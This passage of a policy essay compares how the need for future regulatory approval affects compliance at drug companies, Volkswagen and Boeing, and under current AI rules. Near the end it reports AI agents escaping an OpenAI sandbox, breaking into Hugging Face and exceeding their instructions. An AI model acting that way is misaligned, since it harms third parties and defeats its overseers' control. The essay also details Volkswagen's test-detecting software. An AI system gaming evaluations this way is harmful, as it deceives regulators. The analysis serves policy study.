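Having other drugs in development did not deter these companies, partly because the FDA does not handle most of these offences. The Justice Department and the health department's inspector general pursue kickbacks, and a payment to a doctor gives the FDA's reviewers no evidence about whether the company's next drug works. The FDA's policy of freezing applications would not normally apply either, because it concerns unreliable data. In the compliance inequality, the loss on each later approval is therefore close to zero, however many drugs the company has in development.

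The government can impose a much heavier penalty by stopping Medicare and Medicaid, its two largest health programmes, from paying for a company's drugs. The consumer group Public Citizen reviewed 412 settlements from 1991 to 2017 in *Twenty-seven Years of Pharmaceutical Industry Criminal and Civil Penalties* and knew of no parent company that had been excluded in this way. Excluding one would deprive elderly and poor patients of every drug it makes. Like suspending an approval, which is Carpenter's example, this penalty would harm patients so much that large companies need not take the threat very seriously.

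Settlements also come late, which weakens the threat further. Liu and colleagues found a median of 3.8 years between the alleged misconduct and the settlement, and by then the managers responsible may have left.

In the earlier fraud cases, the need for later approvals may have deterred nearly everyone else. That is harder to believe about illegal marketing, for which authorities penalized 22 of 26 companies. We can't tell from Arnold's count how much more illegal marketing the companies might have done if they had no future drugs to get approved, but the count suggests that good standing with the FDA doesn't generally guarantee that a company obeys the law.

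### Whether the incentive to comply peaks before approval

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that a regulator's power and companies' incentives to comply are greatest just before a product enters the market. After that, the institute says, the FDA's ability to act drops significantly. It draws the same lesson for AI, where regulators would also have to monitor products already in use.

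The record after approval mostly supports this. Companies that had more drugs to submit later have missed deadlines, failed to send reports and broken marketing laws. In March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers who appeared not to have published trial results as the law requires, and asked them to comply voluntarily. It does not make such requests when a company's application is missing a trial, because it can refuse to approve the drug.

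Late studies are still imperfect evidence, since a trial is harder to run once the drug is on sale. The 2022 law comes close to a cleaner comparison, in which the task stays the same and only its timing changes. It moved the start of the confirmatory trial from after approval to before it, and in 2023 the sponsors of ten out of 11 novel drugs met the requirement in time. Some might have started early anyway, but they now had a stronger reason to do so than the prospect of future drugs, which had often not been enough.

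AI Now's claim needs a qualification. Before approval, a company has the most reason to run the tests the regulator wants, but it also has the most to gain from falsifying them, as the generic drug makers did. After approval, it can usually protect its sales just by delaying its studies. Requiring a study before approval therefore makes the company more likely to do it, and perhaps also more tempted to make the results look better than they are.

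Withholding approval until the confirmatory trial is finished also makes patients wait. Each month of delay would cost the hypothetical company about $21 million, and people with a fatal disease may not have long to live. That is why Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way at approval but did not require it to be finished. For the remaining years of the trial, the company is again dealing with a regulator that has already allowed it to sell the drug.

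## Volkswagen and Boeing: frequent and rare certification

Volkswagen needs new certificates every year to sell its cars in the United States, whereas Boeing has certified only two entirely new airliners since 1990, the 777 and the 787. Both companies deceived their regulators. Comparing them is a rough test of whether firms that need approval more often are more honest.

Salvador argues in *Certified Safe* that AI developers will rarely risk their next approval. Boeing, however, misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over the 737 MAX. In a footnote, he offers the possible explanation that success in aviation "does not depend so intensely on constant approval of new ...". If he is right, a company that needs approval every year should be less tempted to mislead its regulator. Yet a few pages earlier he describes how Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, and he does not ask how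 often Volkswagen needed approval.

### Volkswagen's yearly certificates

A car maker may not sell a new car in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues a certificate of conformity, which confirms that the car meets pollution limits. The company applies separately for each model year and for each test group, a set of similar cars that it certifies together. The California Air Resources Board issues the state's own certificates.

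The company tests its own cars and sends the results to EPA. It must also describe and justify anything that changes how the emission controls work. EPA reviews the application and repeats the tests on some cars in its own laboratory. If a feature weakens the controls in normal driving without a good reason, it counts as a defeat device under the law, and EPA will not certify the car.

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed a statement of facts with the Department of Justice, in which it admitted how it had got round these rules. In 2006 its engineers were designing a 2.0-litre diesel engine for the American market. Much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, were about to take full effect. The engineers' supervisors realised that they could not build an engine that met the limits and also attracted enough buyers, so the engineers wrote software to cheat the test.

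Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, running them at speeds that followed published patterns. Volkswagen's software recognised those patterns and ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the law allowed. Volkswagen could therefore pass the test with the same car it sold, whereas the generic drug makers who cheated had to send a laboratory someone else's pills.

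Some engineers objected, and in November 2006 they explained the software to the supervisor of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. He told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught.

Audi, which Volkswagen owns, did something similar with a larger 3.0-litre engine. Those cars cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution. Using enough of it on the road would have required a bigger tank, which would have made the boot smaller and the cars harder to sell.

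Volkswagen sold 2.0-litre diesels with the software for seven model years, from 2009 to 2015. It applied for new certificates each year, and each time a representative signed a statement about the cars' emission controls. The regulators relied on the same published tests every year, and the software was built to pass them, so the seventh review was hardly more likely to expose it than the first. If each review had instead had an independent 10% chance of exposing the software, the chance of exposure over seven years would have been 52%.

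In 2012, parts began to fail in Volkswagen's cars on the road, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode for too long. When they briefed two senior supervisors, each told them to destroy the document explaining the problem. The engineers then made the software better at recognising a test by having it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, which nobody does when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen also installed this version in older cars, through an update it described to regulators and customers as an improvement.

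### How the cheating came to light

Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem by measuring diesel cars' emissions on real roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, had commissioned the study. Two of the three cars tested were Volkswagens, which emitted up to about 40 times the laboratory limit.

At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Volkswagen's Emissions Cheating Allegations* (2016), one congressman said this research cost between $50,000 and $70,000. Christopher Grundler, who ran the EPA's vehicle emissions office, said his office had a budget of roughly $100 million a year. He did not blame that budget for the office having "missed this cheating".

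Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014. Over the following year, the two regulators asked increasingly specific questions, while supervisors at the company decided to hide the software and appear to cooperate. In October, employees gave the California regulator false explanations for the results, including driving patterns. In December, the company recalled almost half a million cars, supposedly to repair them, but California tested the repaired cars and found they still broke the limits.

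By July 2015 the regulators had told Volkswagen they would not approve its 2016 diesels unless it explained the emissions. The Associated Press (*VW executive*, 2015) reported that the company confessed only after this refusal. Diana DeGette, the senior Democrat at the hearing, said Volkswagen was "essentially forced to come clean".

The statement of facts shows that the threat worked less directly. Supervisors asked for a briefing on the American situation and received it on 27 July. On 18 August they approved a script for the next day's meeting with the California regulator. The script continued the deception to get the 2016 cars approved. At the meeting, an employee ignored the script and revealed that some cars treated their emissions differently on the road and in the laboratory. The company formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and EPA issued a notice of violation on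 18 September.

The threat to withhold certificates ended Volkswagen's delay, but it did not persuade the company's managers to tell the truth, even when they risked losing a year's diesel sales in the United States. Volkswagen had spent more than a year answering regulators' questions without saying anything useful, and it could have continued if it had not needed a decision from them. The pending application gave the regulators a reason to insist on a real answer, which they got from one employee.

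The regulators also needed evidence of their own. In January 2015 California had made the same threat over Audi's 3.0-litre cars, saying it would not approve the 2016 models until Audi confirmed that they did not share the problem. On 24 March Audi employees gave that false assurance, and California approved the cars the next day. The threat had given Audi another reason to lie, and the regulators had only its word about these cars, whereas they had road measurements that contradicted what Volkswagen told them about the 2.0-litre cars.

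Regulators discovered the second deception after they changed their tests. On 25 September 2015, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the agency announced that it would start screening cars for defeat devices. Grundler told Congress that his staff would not reveal the new tests to car makers. They did not need to read 100 million lines of code, he said, because they could test cars in unpredictable ways and measure the exhaust emissions. In a letter of 2 November, the California Air Resources Board (2015) described its screening of a 2016 Audi A6 and a 2014 Volkswagen Touareg. EPA issued a second notice of violation the same day, less than six weeks after announcing the new approach. Volkswagen denied the charge at first, but by 19 November it had admitted that every 3.0-litre diesel it had sold in the United States since 2009 had a defeat device.

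### Why yearly approval did not deter Volkswagen

Volkswagen needed a certificate every year, which gave it much to lose but also a reason to cheat each year. According to the statement of facts, the supervisors knew they would not get the certificates if they disclosed the software.

The future-approval incentive works only if a company could win its later approvals honestly. Suppose the American diesels earned Volkswagen $300 million a year, and the company would lose the next five years' certificates if it were caught cheating. In the compliance inequality, this counts as a loss of $1.5 billion. But if Volkswagen could not have certified the diesels honestly, it would have earned none of that money by obeying the rules, so the threat of losing it could not deter the company from cheating in the first place.

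A drug company whose current drug fails usually has others in its pipeline that may work, so cheating would put approvals it could win honestly at risk. Volkswagen's closest equivalent was its petrol cars, which it could sell without the software. A threat to delay their certificates would have been much stronger than a threat to the diesels alone, but the certificates that regulators refused in 2015 were for diesels, and EPA's timeline records no hold on petrol models. The FDA's Application Integrity Policy, by contrast, lets reviewers freeze everything a company submits.

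That leaves fines. Volkswagen paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements over about 590,000 vehicles, or roughly $7,300 per vehicle, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. This was on top of multi-billion-dollar settlements to repair and buy back cars.

In April 2014 a task force warned a Volkswagen manager that, if regulators discovered the software, the company could face a substantial fine for each vehicle. By then Volkswagen had been selling the cars for more than five years, so confessing would have exposed it to fines on all of them. A penalty that grows with every sale discourages a company from starting to cheat, but it also makes stopping more expensive the longer the company waits.

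After the admission, the regulators treated Volkswagen more strictly. The company withdrew its 2016 diesels from certification in October 2015, as Cars.com reported in *VW Withdraws Some 2016 Diesels From EPA Certification*. California rejected its first repair plan, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*. The two agencies did not approve a repair until January 2017, and they were still approving repairs for other models in July 2018. Volkswagen also had to accept an outside monitor for three years, and EPA's *Other Documents and Reports* includes the company's road-test reports for 2017 and 2018. This resembles the strict group in Harrington's model, except that regulators now measured what they had taken on trust before.

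### How Boeing certified the 737 MAX

A type certificate approves the design of an aircraft. The maker proposes a design, agrees with the FAA on how to show that it is safe, and then tests prototypes on the ground and in the air, which can take thousands of flight hours. FAA pilots fly some of the tests. Once the FAA accepts the evidence, the maker can produce aircraft of that design for decades without applying for a new certificate each year.

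A maker that modifies an existing aircraft can ask the FAA to amend the old certificate. The parts that change must generally meet current rules, but much of the rest can keep its approval under earlier rules. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX as an amendment to that certificate in March 2017.

The FAA also delegates much of its review. Boeing employees check parts of the company's own work on the agency's behalf, and by late 2016 they were handling most of the certification plans for the MAX. Delegation saves the FAA from hiring thousands of specialists, but much of what the agency knows about Boeing comes from Boeing's own employees. A drug company has no comparable power to approve parts of its own application.

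In December 2010 Boeing's European rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with engines that used much less fuel. The following summer American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing was in a hurry, so it dropped the idea of an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer, and put new engines on the 737.

The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

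Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX after a short computer course. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed time in a simulator. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which sets training requirements for pilots, would decide whether the course was enough.

In its settlement with the Department of Justice (2021), Boeing accepted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about MCAS. Boeing had originally designed the software to act only at high speeds but later extended it to much lower speeds. The two pilots learned of the change in November 2016 and did not tell the group, which left MCAS out of its report on training. Pilot manuals did not explain MCAS either. Other Boeing employees had told officials elsewhere in the FAA about the change.

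*Certified Safe* recounts that Boeing had also persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the MAX from a crew-alerting requirement. Asking for an exemption is legal, unlike deceiving the officials who decide on training, but both let Boeing avoid requirements that could have made the aircraft more expensive or delayed it.

### The crashes and the criminal case

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after take-off. In both aircraft, false readings from a sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the ban lasted 20 months, according to NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe*.

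In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. Of this, $1.77 billion was for airlines, $500 million was for the families of the dead, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty (AIN, *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds*, 2021). The criminal penalty was less than a tenth of the total, and the agreement did not protect individual employees from prosecution (Michigan Public, 2021). But prosecutors charged only one of the two technical pilots, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

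The penalty was also tiny compared with the cost of the grounding, which Boeing estimated in January 2020 at more than $18 billion. But Boeing incurred that cost because the aircraft was unsafe, not because the company lied to the regulator. The FAA would have had to ground an aircraft that had crashed twice even if Boeing had told it everything about MCAS.

Under the settlement, prosecutors would drop the charge after three years if Boeing met its terms. In May 2024 the Department of Justice told the court that Boeing had breached the settlement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty to the conspiracy charge, but the judge rejected the plea agreement in December 2024.

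The following year the department agreed to drop the case if Boeing paid and invested more than $1.1 billion, including another $445 million for the families, according to Value the Markets' *Justice Department reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he disagreed that this served the public interest. Boeing was not convicted, whereas Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies over its deception.

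### The MAX 7 and the MAX 10

When the two technical pilots kept quiet in 2016, Boeing still had several aircraft to certify, including other versions of the MAX, a longer 787 and the 777X (a large jet based on the 777). The FAA approved the longer 787 and the MAX 9 before the first crash, so the deception could not make those approvals harder to get. Boeing had much more trouble getting the rest approved.

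The FAA certified the MAX 7, the smallest version, in August 2026. Werner (2026) described this in *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification* as the end of a decade-long effort. The FAA certified the MAX 10, the largest version, in October, after a wait that Werner put at five years in *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery* (2026). Boeing is due to deliver the first MAX 10 to the Canadian airline WestJet in 2027. In October 2025, Boeing also postponed the first delivery of the 777X to 2027, seven years later than it had once planned.

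The FAA also watched Boeing's factories more closely. Every aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate before delivery, and Boeing employees had been issuing these on the agency's behalf. The FAA took over this task for the MAX in 2019 and gave only part of it back to Boeing in September 2025. After a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the agency also limited how many MAX jets Boeing could build each month.

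We can't tell from the length of the delays how much of them was a response to Boeing's dishonesty. The crashes would have made any regulator more cautious, and in 2020 Congress tightened certification for every aircraft maker. The system that keeps ice off the engines of the MAX 7 and MAX 10 could also overheat and damage the engine housing. Boeing asked for an exemption so that it could deliver the MAX 7 before fixing this fault, but withdrew the request weeks after the panel blew out. A redesigned part ended the wait, which suggests that the FAA was not simply punishing the company.

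Congress also made an exception for Boeing. The 2020 law would have stopped the FAA from certifying the two aircraft after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. Shortly before the deadline, Congress lifted this restriction and required safety improvements to the MAX instead. According to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026), the October approval also triggers new requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet. Lawmakers had strong reasons not to block the aircraft, since Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners. Boeing was in a similar position to a drug company whose product patients cannot get elsewhere.

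Customers were willing to wait too, and airlines had ordered 1,555 of the MAX 10 by the time the FAA certified it, according to Airways Magazine's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 After Years of Delays*. An airliner can sell for decades, so a manufacturer whose approval comes late can still make many of the sales later instead of losing them. Delay is therefore less harmful than it is for a drug whose patent is about to expire. Even so, at a discount rate of 10% a year, a profit that arrives five years late is worth 38% less today.

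### Does approval frequency explain the difference?

| | Volkswagen | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| How often it needed approval | Every model year, for each test group | Rarely for a new type, more often for new versions |
| People involved in the deception | Supervisors and engineers over nine years | Two technical pilots, according to the settlement |
| Pressure | Stricter limits that its engine could not meet | Lost orders to Airbus and a promise of little pilot training |
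| How it came to light | Independent road tests, then an employee's disclosure | The investigation of a fatal crash |
| Time from first sales to discovery | About seven years | Less than two years |
| Later applications | 2016 diesels withdrawn, repairs approved from 2017 | MAX 7 and MAX 10 approved in 2026 |

Volkswagen, which needed approval every year, cheated for longer than Boeing and involved far more people. We would expect the opposite from Salvador's footnote, so the frequency of approval cannot be the main reason why one firm cheats and another does not.

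His footnote also understates how much Boeing depended on the FAA. New aircraft types are rare, but Boeing regularly needs approval for new versions and for each aircraft it delivers. Salvador considers the number of later approvals Boeing needed but ignores their value. A six-month delay to an aircraft with more than a thousand orders could cost Boeing more than the same delay to several drugs would cost a pharmaceutical company.

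The ordinary review was unlikely to expose either company's deception. Volkswagen's software recognised the test, and the training experts relied on Boeing's technical pilots for information about the aircraft. Both companies also stood to gain a lot. Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen's American business, told Congress that he personally suspected "pressure in the system" to find solutions, along with pressure on costs. Simulator training could have undermined one of the main selling points of Boeing's MAX against the Airbus.

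Frequent approval seems to have mattered more after suspicions arose. EPA and California could easily hurt Volkswagen by refusing to certify its 2016 diesels, without ordering anyone to stop driving the cars already on the road. The FAA did not have to recertify the MAX each year. After the Lion Air crash it could issue warnings or ground the fleet, and it let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash, more than four months later. A pending certificate might not have changed that decision, but it would have given the FAA something to withhold while it asked Boeing for more information.

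The comparison is seriously limited because Volkswagen and Boeing differ in their products, regulators and testing methods as well as in how often they need approval. Any of these differences could explain why they behaved differently. Fiat Chrysler and Daimler later settled American claims that their diesels also had undisclosed emissions software, so Volkswagen was not the only company that yearly certification failed to deter. But as with the drug frauds, we can't tell from these cases how many other companies stayed honest.

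A better test would compare companies that face the same regulator and the same tests but apply for certification at different rates. EPA certifies engines from makers with many test groups and from makers with only one or two. It could test a random sample of vehicles from both kinds of maker on the road to see whether those with more certificates at stake cheated less often. EPA would have to choose the vehicles and routes without telling the makers, because otherwise the results would reflect how well they had prepared.

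## How AI developers behave under the rules now in force

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, can release a new model in the United States without anyone's permission, whereas Volkswagen needed a certificate before it could sell a diesel car there. Most of the rules now in force for frontier AI are disclosure rules, which require developers to publish plans or report incidents but not to get approval before release. China comes closest to requiring approval.

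| Rule | Applies from | What large developers must do | Must a regulator approve a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, notify the state of critical incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No |
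| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Document the model, test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | No, but the European Commission can have a model withdrawn |
| China's generative AI measures | August 2023 | Carry out a security assessment and file the service with the regulator | In practice yes, for services open to the Chinese public |

### Disclosure rules in the United States and Europe

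SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases. The law firm ZwillGen puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is about 18 hours of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

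Before passing the bill, lawmakers lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also let companies keep risk assessments of internal deployment (a developer's own use of a model within the company) out of public view. The state receives summaries of these assessments but must keep them confidential. It will publish only anonymised yearly summaries of incidents, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The fullest record of a company's conduct will therefore be held by a state office that has no power to grant or withhold approval.

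SB 53 may do more to raise the chance of detection. It prohibits retaliation against employees who work on risk and requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns. These measures could matter a great deal, since it was a former manager who exposed Ranbaxy. However, lawmakers removed contractors from the protection against retaliation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the government some means of checking them.

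New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further on verification and will require an outside auditor to confirm that a company keeps its own safety commitments. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) describes this audit requirement as the first in the country.

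The EU has the heaviest penalties of the Western regimes. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The FDA has a similar power to withdraw drugs already on sale, which it has used reluctantly.

Federal testing before release is voluntary in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements since 2024 with a government institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none has become law.

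The government can still cut off access to a model abruptly. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. According to Faegre Drinker, the government issued an export-control directive three days later that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. It understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but objected that the vulnerabilities involved were minor and already known.

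The directive hurt Anthropic as much in the short run as a refused approval would have. But the company had no published standard to meet beforehand and no application in which a good record could have helped it. If a government may pull a model at any time for reasons a developer cannot predict, the developer has less to gain from years of careful compliance.

### China's security assessments

China's system is the closest example of repeated approval for AI. A company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must assess the service's security and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. This is legally a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch.

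A technical standard from 2024 describes the tests. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The second requirement stops a company from passing with a model that refuses nearly everything.

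In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the review the first time, for reasons unclear to the company. Staff asked peers at other firms for advice, made adjustments and passed on the second attempt, but the process took months. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that the review can cause the kind of delay on which the future-approval incentive depends.

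The Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, including 238 that year. It publishes only the services it accepts, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate. They also can't check whether a company with an offence on its record waits longer to have its next service accepted, which would be the most useful thing to learn from China.

There is better evidence that some firms skip the filing altogether. The CAC said it acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, whose targets included unfiled services. Many were probably small apps whose makers had no later models to get approved. That would fit the future-approval incentive, but small firms are also more likely not to know the rules.

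The Chinese rules do not cover internal deployment, because they exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. The tests also focus on what a model writes. Any official can check a company's claims about political content by typing a question, so honesty about that content is weak evidence that the company would be honest about whether its model can hack a bank.

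### Meta's Llama 4 and the LMArena ranking

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Meta in second place, but it came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

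This resembled the generic drug makers' product substitution, except that Meta had mentioned in its announcement that the score belonged to an experimental version. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Meta replied that it experimented with many custom variants, and one of its vice presidents denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

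Meta had also tested 27 variants privately on LMArena before the launch, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) by Singh and colleagues. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best result will tend to report an inflated score, even if the variants are equally good, because some will score high by chance. Drug regulators guard against this kind of selective reporting by making companies register their trials in advance.

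Meta broke no law, and LMArena had no approval to refuse, but the episode shows how much detection depends on access to the model. Users noticed within days that the released model differed from the one on the website, because anyone could download it and compare the two. Volkswagen's software, by contrast, went undiscovered for about seven years. Most frontier models run only on their developers' own computers, so a developer could change one after an official test and outsiders would find that much harder to prove.

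### Late safety reports and an alleged breach of SB 53

Developers have repeatedly released models before publishing the expected safety reports. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a brief first report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a pledge made at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments and that the early release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report and said none was needed because the model was not at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a report in August.

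The promises were voluntary, so each of these companies could decide what counted as a release or a frontier model. SB 53 has since required a report whenever a company releases a new frontier model. If late reports became rarer after January 2026, that would suggest that even a small fine changes behaviour, at least when anyone can see whether a company has complied.

It is harder to tell whether a company has followed its own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. The model had reached that level, but the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place.

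OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but pointed to the safety report released with the model, where it had said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. California does not appear to have announced any penalty over the allegation.

The dispute shows a weakness in a law that lets a company write the rule it must follow. Prosecutors can enforce a precise framework, so a cautious legal department will prefer a vague one. A drug company can't claim after a disappointing trial that it meant a different measure of success, because the FDA has already seen the trial plan.

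Companies can also weaken their promises openly. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, but it softened that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar promises. xAI, which considers its training data a trade secret, sued to block a separate California law that makes developers disclose their training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). None of this is evasion, and a company that sues at least tells the regulator that it objects.

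### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI will accelerate AI research beyond what people can manage. In its public report of August 2026, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but estimated it at less than a factor of two. It let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read a longer private version.

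The private version of the report was less reassuring, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report's numbers that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

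Since 1.97 is less than two, the public statement was accurate on that indicator. But most readers would have taken it to mean that the acceleration was comfortably below two, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

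Anthropic sets its own threshold for automated research, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on changes to that threshold since the previous report. In May, METR (2026) found that the previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on expected progress, not on what current models had done.

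Nothing suggests that Anthropic falsified its figures, and METR could compare the two versions only because Anthropic had shown it both. In the August report, Anthropic also admitted that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, had a gap that the company failed to notice for eleven months, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). As a result, the company lowered its assessment of how well it had protected against chemical and biological misuse. A developer that expected a regulator to delay its next model over such an admission would have more reason both to prevent the gap and to keep quiet about it.

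### What the Hugging Face break-in has cost OpenAI

In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from an OpenAI test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards for the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test days after Hugging Face had contained it, and disclosed its part on 21 July. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

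OpenAI did not have to tell California that its models had escaped their sandbox. SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, as KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out. In August OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

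State officials reacted quickly. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August. California opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of the month and sued on 16 November. Four months is fast compared with the FDA's response to Ranbaxy, though the break-in had already been admitted when California began investigating.

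California's allegations go well beyond what OpenAI has admitted. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

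In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman said the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. No court has yet decided the dispute.

California sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the competition law. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalty would be $400,000. If it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, the penalty would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it tests its models, which could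 cost more than the $400,000 penalty.

OpenAI also delayed its own work several times in the months after the break-in.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI delayed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Development of Astra, its next generation of models | Astra's hacking abilities, under OpenAI's own safety framework |
| By 18 August | Two weeks of model testing, Astra's training and its largest planned training run | An overhaul of its research systems after the break-in |
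| Late September | Training of its most advanced models | Agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites |
| 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had failed safety and alignment tests |

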